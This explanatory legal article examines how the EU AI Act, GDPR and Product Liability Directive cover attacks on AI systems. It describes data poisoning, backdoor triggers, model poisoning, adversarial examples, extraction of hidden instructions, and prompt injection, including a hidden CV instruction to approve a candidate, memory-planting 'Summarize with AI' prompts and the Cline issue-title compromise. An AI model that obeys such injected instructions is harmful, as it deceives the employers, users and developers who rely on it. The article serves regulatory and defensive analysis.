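# How AI law covers data poisoning, evasion and other attacks on AI systems, and how conformity assessment can test for them

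## What are attacks on AI systems, and what is a conformity assessment?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, fail or reveal protected information by exploiting how it learns or processes input. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, usually before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements. Toys, lifts and medical devices have gone through such procedures in Europe for decades. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which must show, among other things, that they are resistant to attack.

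Attacks are deliberate, but AI systems also fail without being attacked. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine. The new images look slightly different, and a model trained on the old ones may start to make mistakes. A law may well require protection against this kind of failure too.

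### Where the attacks strike

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. To make a spam filter, for example, developers collect examples instead of writing rules for recognising spam, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (internal numbers, billions of them in a large model) until its outputs fit those examples. Developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained. Once in operation, the model receives inputs its developers have never seen. An attacker can exploit each of these steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, mainly distinguishes attacks during training, which influence what the model learns, from attacks after deployment, which work through the model's inputs and outputs.

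Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data a model learns from. In one of the oldest examples, a 2008 research demonstration, an attacker defeats a spam filter without breaking into a mail server, by sending spam padded with words that are common in ordinary mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages, it associates the ordinary words with spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless. Large language models, which learn to generate text from enormous quantities of it, are exposed to the same kind of attack on a larger scale because much of their training text comes from the open web. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. It is unknown whether the campaign has harmed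 any model.

Unlike that indiscriminate poisoning, a backdoor usually does not show up in a model's performance figures. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class the researchers had picked. Vassilev and colleagues report that later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A model with a backdoor can easily pass a test on clean images, because none of them contains the trigger.

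In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or component, and everyone who builds on it may inherit the tampering. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, tried this in 2026 on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the test cost under $100 and took about an hour.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a model in operation, without altering the model itself, so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Criminals tend to use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more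 than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. A test that tried only mathematically optimised changes would miss such attacks.

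Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document they have to process as one stretch of text. An attacker adds instructions to that text to change the model's behaviour. The injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they are in a document or page the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter does not see the line, but the screening system may act on it.

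Ordinary businesses do this as well. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. Many assistants now keep such notes between conversations, so a single click could influence their advice for months. Microsoft counted attempts, however, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

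A confidentiality attack extracts training data, parameters or hidden instructions from a model. Sometimes the attacker only wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's files, that would be enough to disclose a diagnosis. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a well-known older case in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with one typed request. Liu's method was a direct prompt injection and the result was a loss of confidentiality, so one event can fall into two of these categories.

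It can also be hard to tell at which stage an attack took place. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), groups that plant falsehoods online for AI systems to pick up once got a claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. It is unclear whether the system picked up the claim in training or retrieved it from the web during the search. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard from two European standards bodies, defines data poisoning broadly enough to cover both, but Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage.

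### A case from February 2026

Cline makes a programming assistant that developers install on their computers. In December 2025 the company set up an AI agent (a language model that can take actions, here running commands) to sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent read every one. An attacker could therefore write instructions in a report's title that made the agent run commands, and could then reach the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

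According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and the company did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown party used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of the program, which stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting a security blog, reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The damage was slight because the altered version only installed another, legitimate program without asking, but an attacker could have used the same access to deliver something much worse.

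Cline was not unusually careless by the standards of the field. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In December, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending AI agents prompts designed to collect data from the machines the agents ran on. The company had used these prompts as an anti-abuse measure.

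### Why passwords and patches do not remove the weakness

Most of the attacks above require neither unauthorized access, which passwords prevent, nor errors in code, which patches correct. The person with the stickers never logs in, and the job applicant uploads a CV to a form meant for CVs. The weakness lies in parameters set during training rather than in a faulty line of code, and nobody can tell which parameters to change by reading billions of numbers.

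David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never treat the contents of a form as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it processes a developer's instruction in the same way as a sentence in a CV. Filters that block known phrases help little because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, and advises developers to limit what a system can do after an attack succeeds.

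Defences against evasion and poisoning are not much better. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack proofs like those for much of modern cryptography, which show that it is secure under stated conditions. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. Such defences have a poor record. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team defeated thirteen defences by designing an attack for each. Training a model on adversarial examples does help, but it usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. A technique called randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes below a certain size, and typically for only some of the inputs.

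Conventional security still matters, because access controls on training data make poisoning harder, and a correctly replaced credential would have stopped the unauthorised release in Cline's case. CEN-CENELEC's draft treats such measures as necessary but leaves them to other standards. It assumes that no one can eliminate the risk of attacks specific to AI.

### How EU product law works

If no provider can promise that its AI system is immune to attack, the law has to require a lower level of protection, and someone has to decide what that level is. EU product law has a standard way of dividing up this work, called the New Legislative Framework. Nolte and colleagues explain that the AI Act builds on it.

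The legislature writes only broad requirements. The AI Act reserves its full set of requirements for high-risk AI systems, which it identifies by their use or by the regulated product they are part of. One of these requirements is an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses, so a screening system like the one in David C's example counts as high-risk.

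Technical standards turn a word like "appropriate" into things an engineer can check, such as performance levels and test methods. The Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. If the Commission accepts the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker may take another route, but then has to demonstrate compliance without this presumption. Few will want to, so the committees that draft standards have a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice. The AI standards are late. The Commission's request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, but the cybersecurity draft went out for comment only in May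 2026.

Before a product is sold, someone must check that it meets the requirements. The makers of many products do this themselves, running the tests and compiling technical documentation. For other products, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a state, to do the assessment. Under the toy rules, for example, a toymaker may assess a toy itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it must submit the toy to a notified body. The AI Act has its own rules on who assesses what.

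The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The declaration states that the product meets the law and makes the maker responsible for that statement. On many products, the CE marking is based only on the maker's own assessment, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval.

After a product goes on sale, market surveillance authorities in each member state can demand its documentation, test it, and order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. This supervision probably matters more for AI than for toys, because attackers can invent new techniques after the assessment.

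### What "binding" means

A rule is binding if an authority or a court can enforce it, for instance with a fine or a ban on sales. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, but not all of its text is binding. The articles create the duties and the annexes specify them. The recitals, numbered paragraphs at the front, give the reasons, and Nolte and colleagues note that they are not strictly binding. If an attack appeared only in a recital, a court might use that recital to interpret an article, but a provider could not break the law by disregarding the recital alone.

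Many other texts on AI security look official but are not legally binding. NIST notes in a footnote that its classification of attacks does not have the force of law. Through its AI Pact, the Commission invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations, but joining is voluntary. David C's article is advice. Such texts can still gain legal force indirectly when a contract or statute refers to them, and they often influence what experts regard as good practice.

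Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one creates a legal presumption of conformity with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's draft will not have this effect until the Commission cites a finished version in the Official Journal. Until then, a provider that met every clause of the draft would still have to prove compliance in some other way.

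## Does a law that never mentions attacks still require protection against them?

A law that never mentions attacks usually still requires protection against them, though less firmly than a law that names them, and for some attacks it requires hardly any. Many binding laws impose only a general duty, such as "appropriate cybersecurity". Even the AI Act mostly uses general wording. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) count at least 20 duties in the Act that concern security, safety or robustness, and find an explicit demand for protection from adversarial attacks in only one, Article 15(5). Other duties cover attacks only through their consequences. For example, a provider has to report a serious incident whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it. The wording is also open to interpretation.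 In the list of duties in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), cybersecurity has to be "appropriate" in one article, "suitable" in another and "adequate" in a third.

### A test for coverage

Suppose a law requires the maker of a machine to prevent injuries, without saying how they might happen. If people could foreseeably cause an injury by sticking tape over a sensor, the maker seems to have a duty to guard against that. This inference depends on three conditions, each of which can fail.

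A general duty covers an attack only if the attack is a foreseeable cause of the harm that the duty addresses. Published research and recorded incidents make it hard to call an attack unforeseeable. After the mass attempts to fool ID.me's identity checks, no provider of face checks can plausibly say that it could not have foreseen such attacks. A general duty can therefore come to cover more attacks without any amendment, as researchers and criminals find new methods. But a duty to protect people's health does not cover the theft of a company's model, however predictable the theft, because the harm is of a different kind.

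For a general safety duty to require protection against attacks, it must also cover deliberate acts by outsiders, and some safety rules cover only faults, wear and clumsy users. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as separating the two, with its robustness requirement covering accidents and its cybersecurity requirement covering deliberate acts. Engineers often divide them differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, puts adversarial examples under robustness, next to sensor noise and typing errors, because they reveal weaknesses in a model that matter even when nobody is attacking it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points to a technical standard that likewise groups adversarial data with biased and invalid data. Whether a law that required only "robustness" covered evasion might therefore depend on whose definition a court adopted.

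Finally, reasonable measures must exist, since laws seldom require the impossible. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act to ALARP, a principle from safety regulation that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. No known defence stops every attack on an AI system, but a partial measure can still be reasonable. A provider can limit what the system can do, have a person check doubtful results, or warn customers about a weakness. This condition therefore mostly affects how much protection a duty requires, and will rarely rule out the duty altogether.

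These three conditions help classify a clause as an explicit requirement, partial coverage or no coverage. A clause is an explicit requirement for the systems it applies to if the binding text names the attack and demands measures against it. Coverage is partial if the text does not name the attack but all three conditions hold, or if it names the attack but protects only some systems, binds only some actors or covers only some forms of the attack. There is no coverage if the text does not name the attack and any condition fails. Each classification applies to one combination of clause, attack and system, because the same statute can name data poisoning, cover another attack only by inference and not cover a third.

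A law that covers attacks only partially still imposes a legal duty, but an assessment under it can leave out a particular attack. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a safety argument for a driverless train's track detector, which analyses camera images. The risk analysis rated the likelihood of someone crafting adversarial examples against the detector as negligibly small, so the safety argument treated resistance to them as not relevant. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use had to approve that reasoning, and it may well be right for this train. But the exclusion rested on one estimate, and the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to what people will do once they find a method. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Under that definition, a low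 probability alone should not justify excluding an attack that could cause a collision.

### Article 15(5) without its list

The AI Act names specific attacks only in the last subparagraph of Article 15(5). As the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives it, that subparagraph requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. We can therefore ask whether the Act would still require protection against these attacks if the legislature had left out that subparagraph and kept everything else.

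One example of a high-risk system is a CV-screening tool whose provider downloaded a pre-trained language model and trained it further on employers' past applications. None of the duties below binds this provider yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

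*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and derives from them 40 sources of risk specific to AI. Only five of the 40 rest on the deleted subparagraph. The general entry, vulnerability to cybersecurity-related attacks, remains because it comes from Article 15(1). The four people who classified the requirements were AI engineers and researchers at a single institution, so their list is an engineering reading rather than a legal opinion. The count also doesn't show the large differences between attacks, which the table sets out.

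| Attack on the CV tool | Remaining duties that reach it | Strength of the remaining coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Resilience (15(5)), data quality (10), risk management (9) | Fairly strong |
| Model poisoning | Resilience (15(5)), risk management (9) | Moderate: the provider may never see the original data |
| Evasion | Resilience (15(5)), sometimes risk management (9) | Strong |
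| Extraction of training data | Cybersecurity (15(1)), risk management (9) | Arguable |
| Extraction of model parameters | Cybersecurity (15(1)) | Weak |

Article 9 imposes the broadest of these duties. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. Schnitzer and colleagues found 18 requirements in this article, none of which concerns a specific AI risk. They call the article a "meta-requirement", which leaves the provider to work out what the risks are.

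Arguments that Article 9 covers attackers tend to rely on the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the Act, interprets the article as requiring an assessment of use by a malicious actor. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, which does not exclude deliberate behaviour. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, treats getting around a system's safeguards as foreseeable misuse when discussing the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. This supports reading Article 9 the same way, but it is only a recital, and it concerns a different article.

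The word "use" is harder to apply to these attacks. When an applicant doctors a CV, it is the recruiter who uses the screening tool, exactly as the provider intended. Someone who plants poisoned text on a website may not know that the tool exists. These attacks fit better under Article 9(2)(a), which concerns risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose.

Whether an attack counts as misuse may affect what the provider must do about it. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the step that requires risk management measures refers only to risks identified under point (a). Misuse comes under point (b), which requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks. But Article 9(5) calls for the reduction of risks identified and evaluated under the whole paragraph, so a provider that ignored misuse on this ground would risk non-compliance. An outsider's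 attack on a system in normal use does not raise this problem, because it falls under point (a).

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Read literally, this limit excludes attacks that nothing could mitigate from risk management, even though they might be the most dangerous. In practice few attacks should be excluded, because telling the employer about a weakness is itself a form of mitigation.

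For poisoning, the provider also has to meet the data quality rules. RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, which reproduces the amended text, requires data governance to address how the provider collected the data and where it came from. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A poisoned record with a false label is an error, and a provider that checks where its data came from might catch it.

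But poisoned data can be accurate. In the 2008 spam attack, every planted message was correctly labelled as spam, and the filter still learned the wrong lesson. The legislature had other problems in mind, since the aims of data quality stated in *Recital 67*, as shown on Mishcon de Reya's page, are performance, safety and the avoidance of discrimination. A provider could check its applications for balance between men and women and still miss a small group of records that plant a backdoor. Checks on the provider's own data also don't reveal whether someone tampered with the model it downloaded.

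The remaining text of Article 15(5) fills much of this gap. It still requires high-risk systems to be resilient to "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Poisoning is an attempt to alter performance. Evasion fits the wording even better, because adversarial examples are designed to alter the output.

The sentence also has an advantage over Article 9, because an authority does not have to show that anyone's health, safety or rights are at stake. If an applicant adds invisible keywords to a CV and gets an undeserved interview, this mostly harms the employer and whoever lost the place. The resilience duty applies to that system even though it is debatable whether the harm is a risk to fundamental rights, just as it applies to robot-assisted surgery, where an attack would clearly put health at risk.

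The deleted words matter most for extraction. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that Article 15 concerns interference with a system, not the theft or copying of a model. Someone could send the CV tool ordinary queries and infer from its scores whether a particular person's application was in the training data. This technique, called membership inference, doesn't alter the tool's use, outputs or performance. A request that gets the model to reproduce its training data might count as altering an output, but that reading is strained.

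The general duty of appropriate cybersecurity in Article 15(1) is a better basis, because security specialists normally count confidentiality as part of cybersecurity. Recital 76 supports this reading: the version published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, names membership inference and refers to attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". A stricter experiment would delete those words too, since the question is what a law requires if it never mentions attacks. Protection against extraction would then depend on the word "cybersecurity" and, for the applicants' privacy, on Article 9. Article 9 would not protect the model's parameters, because their theft hurts the provider's business but not necessarily anyone's rights.

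One narrow protection would remain in any case. The July amendments, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, add Article 4a, which covers sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, that providers process to detect and correct bias. Providers must protect this data with state-of-the-art security and restrict access to it. The article would not cover a membership inference attack on other training data.

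### Two general EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a stronger safeguard against extraction than the AI Act would be without its list of attacks. Article 32 requires organisations that process personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It doesn't mention attacks on AI, but it refers to unlawful as well as accidental loss, alteration and disclosure of data, so it clearly covers deliberate acts. If an outsider can learn from a clinic's model that a named person was a cancer patient, that is the kind of disclosure the article addresses. The clinic could also take reasonable measures against it, such as returning answers without precise confidence scores. All three conditions are therefore met, and the GDPR partially covers extraction.

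Whether Article 32 covers the other attacks depends on their connection to personal data. An attacker who fools face recognition with printed eyeglass frames could gain unauthorised access to someone else's account. Stickers on a road sign expose nobody's data, so Article 32 does not cover them. Poisoning is covered if the attacker changes existing personal records, but coverage is much less clear if the attacker only publishes misleading new text for a crawler to collect. Within these limits, the GDPR reaches further than the AI Act because it applies to AI systems of any risk level. It has also applied since 2018, while the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply for another year or more.

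The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay compensation when a defective product causes harm, rather than requiring anyone to protect the product before sale. It expressly treats software as a product. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

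The directive is unusually clear that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim when that act and a defect together cause the damage. A recital gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming the attacker if the vulnerability made the product defective. The condition about reasonable measures also takes a different form here, because a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The manufacturer can usually escape liability for a defect that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed. This defence looks weak for attacks that researchers have been publishing since 2008 or 2017.

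The directive's main limit is the type of harm it covers. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. Someone hit by a vehicle because of an adversarial example can have a claim, but a rejected job applicant does not, nor does a patient whose data leaked from a model without causing any of these harms. The directive thus partly covers evasion and poisoning of physical products, but not most extraction attacks.

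### What naming an attack adds

When a law names an attack, the legislature has already decided that the attack is foreseeable and that the duty covers deliberate acts. An authority enforcing the AI Act against the provider of the CV tool would not need experts to establish either point, so the only dispute would be whether the provider's measures were appropriate. Private claimants could also benefit, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once the high-risk duties apply, a person injured through a poisoned medical system could probably rely on Article 15(5), which names data poisoning.

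A law that names attacks alerts makers to them. Someone at a small firm who reads "appropriate cybersecurity" may think only of passwords and patches. Naming an attack also makes it something the provider's file has to cover. If the file contains nothing on poisoning, an assessor can see the gap without knowing much about machine learning. Under a general obligation, the file won't mention a risk that nobody thought of. Where the law names evasion, a provider may still conclude that measures against it are unnecessary, as with the driverless train, but it has to make that argument where an assessor can examine it.

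Naming attacks in the law also gives a mandate to the standards bodies that fill in the technical detail. A committee working only from the word "cybersecurity" could write a respectable standard on access control and encryption alone. If the law names poisoning, a standard that omits it leaves part of the requirement uncovered, and following that standard gives no presumption of conformity for that part.

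Naming an attack in a law does not set the required level of protection. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives providers of hiring tools a compliance checklist, with a question about which thresholds indicate an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The list in Article 15(5) sets no such thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* similarly argues that an instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test until someone specifies which changes to the input matter for the intended use.

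### The case against lists

Lists of attacks become outdated, and legislatures do not often revise them. The EU adopted the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use, and the Act does not include prompt injection among the attacks it names. When the legislature amended the Act in July 2026, it reworded the data quality article and added two prohibited practices, but did not change Articles 9 and 15.

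A list also encourages box-ticking. A provider that knows what the assessor will look for can run one convenient test for each named attack and neglect the attack its product is most likely to face. For example, the makers of a phishing detector could tick off "adversarial examples" without trying the crude edits that real attackers used.

The legal objection to listing specific attacks is that the list may weaken the general duty. Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others. A provider could therefore argue that a legislature that named four kinds of attack deliberately left out a fifth.

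The Act's open-ended wording largely answers that last objection. Article 15(5) requires that the technical solutions "include" measures against the named attacks, and it separately imposes a general duty of resilience. Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive. Schnitzer and colleagues likewise treat the risks named in the Act as a minimum, because Article 9 still requires providers to look for others.

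Open wording only partly solves the problem of a list of attacks going out of date. An unlisted attack is covered only by the general obligation, so an authority has to argue from scratch whether the attack was foreseeable, whether the obligation extends to deliberate acts, and which measures were reasonable. The legal basis for requiring protection is therefore weakest for the newest attacks, which makers are also least likely to have considered. A list that officials can update would help. The July amendments already let the Commission revise Annex XIV, a list of AI system types used in designating notified bodies, in light of technical progress. The legislature could list attacks in a similar annex, though makers would then face changing requirements. Either approach would still allow box-ticking, since a provider could run a weak test against any listed attack, however recently it was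 added.

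## What does the EU AI Act require against the attacks it names?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take technical measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". How strong the measures must be depends mainly on the harm an attack could do and on what engineers currently know how to prevent, and they do not have to stop every attack.

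These duties are in Article 15, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act site. Paragraph 1 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks. Schnitzer and colleagues treat the three subparagraphs of paragraph 5 as separate requirements. The first is a general duty of resilience, the second governs how strong the protection must be, and the third lists the attacks. A provider can therefore address every listed attack and still breach the general duty.

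### Whose attacks count

The general duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. "Unauthorised" is better read as lacking permission to manipulate the result, even if the person has permission to supply an input. On this reading, the duty can cover a job applicant who hides text in a CV, although the employer invited the applicant to upload one. If "unauthorised" meant having no permission to access the system, the duty would exclude that applicant and most evasion attacks, since attackers usually submit adversarial examples through the ordinary input. The legislature can hardly have meant that, because the same paragraph names evasion.

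Recital 76, in the Future of Life Institute's version, refers to "malicious" third parties, but the binding text does not require malice, and a recital cannot add that condition. This matters, for example, for the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which would probably describe their hidden prompts as marketing. The words "third parties" are harder to read broadly. A recruiter who manipulates the employer's screening tool to favour a friend works for the deployer, so it is doubtful that the general duty covers this.

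The attacker must also exploit a vulnerability, a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues define it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, a definition they take from CVE, the American catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. An applicant who invents a degree also changes the screening tool's output, but it is difficult to call this a weakness of the system because a human reader would fall for the same lie.

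### The attacks on the list

The third subparagraph applies only to "AI specific vulnerabilities". To identify them, Nolte and colleagues propose that the provider imagine replacing the AI model with human-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI.

Two CVs that look equally innocent to a recruiter can exploit vulnerabilities that the Act treats differently. A hidden instruction to approve the candidate has no effect on a screening program that merely counts keywords, so this vulnerability is specific to AI. Hidden keywords in white type would work against the keyword counter at least as well as against a language model, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI. The provider has to deal with both, because the general duty covers system vulnerabilities, including AI-specific ones, but only the first can trigger the more detailed requirements of the third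 subparagraph.

Researchers have studied most of the listed attacks for years. The Act describes model poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which clearly covers a language model that the provider downloads and trains further. The wording fits less well if the provider uses someone else's finished model without training it further, as in the recruitment system that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines. The general duty would still apply to tampering with that model.

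"Model flaws" fits poorly with the other entries. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning research has no established term of this kind, and that in software a "flaw" often means a mistake in the code. The other entries are attacks that work even on a model without such mistakes. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

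This seems to be the most sensible reading. If the term meant only bugs, it would add little to ordinary cybersecurity, and if it meant every imperfection in a model, it would duplicate the robustness duty in paragraph 4. But the proposed reading is nearly circular, because a vulnerability is more or less a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The term might work as a catch-all for attacks that the legislature did not name, but a provider accused of neglecting a "model flaw" could reasonably object that nobody had explained what one was. Nolte and colleagues want standards or Commission guidelines to define the term.

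### What the five verbs mean for data poisoning

For each listed attack, the provider must take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" it, where appropriate. The Act does not define these verbs, but their meaning is fairly clear from an example. Suppose the CV tool learns from several employers' past applications, and an attacker breaks into one employer's archive and adds 200 fake applications that all list the same obscure certificate and are all recorded as having led to a job. The trained tool then favours anyone who lists that certificate, so the attacker has created a backdoor.

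To prevent this, the provider could accept only records whose origin an employer can document, and limit how much of the training data comes from any one employer. To detect it, the provider could search the data for details that almost always accompany a successful outcome. It could also change one detail at a time in test CVs and look for sudden jumps in the ranking. Neither detection method is reliable, because the provider does not know which detail to look for.

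After discovering the attack, the provider responds by suspending the tool or restoring an earlier version, and by warning employers so that they can recheck their shortlists. It resolves the problem by deleting the false records and retraining the model, which is possible only if it kept a clean copy of the data and a record of where the data came from. "Control for" is the least clear of the verbs. It probably means limiting the damage from attacks that nobody has noticed, for instance by having recruiters read a random sample of the CVs that the tool ranked low.

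A provider that only filters its training data has taken no measures to respond to, resolve or control for attacks, which are three of the five things the Act lists. The Act requires these measures only "where appropriate", so a provider may leave some out, but it should be able to explain why. A company that trains its model from scratch, without any pre-trained components, has a good reason to take no measures against model poisoning. The rarity of an attack is a much weaker reason.

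Providers that build on someone else's model have less control over all this. If the downloaded model is poisoned, the CV tool's provider usually cannot retrain it and has to replace it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which academics wrote with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, stresses that the provider of the finished high-risk system remains responsible for compliance. Yet the supplier of a closed model may withhold information the provider needs, and even an open model can be too opaque for the provider to inspect usefully.

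Poisoning usually happens during development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exemption does little to protect a provider that sells a poisoned tool, because Article 15(1) governs how providers design and develop the systems they sell. Once the tool is on sale, an authority can ask what the provider did to protect the training data.

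### How much protection is enough

The second subparagraph requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take "risks" to mean risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the only kinds the Act specifically addresses, and "relevant circumstances" to mean any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. Article 8(1) adds the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A defence that one laboratory published last month is not yet generally acknowledged, but a provider would struggle to justify leaving out one that most of its competitors use. Unlike the GDPR's security article, neither provision mentions cost. A provider can still argue that a measure would be disproportionate, but it has less text to rely on.

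If "risks" has this narrow meaning, the Act may require little protection against some attacks that it names. For example, the confidentiality attacks it lists include extracting a model's parameters, which mainly hurts the provider's business. The provider should still consider this attack, because a thief can use the stolen copy to develop adversarial examples in private, which could put other applicants' rights at risk.

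The choice of the word "appropriate" seems to matter little. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could suggest a lower standard in English, but Nolte and colleagues note that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both terms.

Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures. This residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. A provider therefore cannot offset a serious exposure to poisoning with excellent results against evasion. It must also consider whether many small risks add up to a large one.

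Before accepting a risk, a provider must eliminate or reduce it through design, as far as technically feasible, under Article 9(5). It must then mitigate what it cannot eliminate, where appropriate, and give deployers the necessary information and, if appropriate, training. The provider of the CV tool could easily strip out any text that is invisible to a human reader. Because this is feasible, the provider could not skip it on the ground that few applicants hide text or that recruiters would probably notice. It could not strip out cleverly worded visible text in the same way, so it would have to address that risk through mitigation, information and training.

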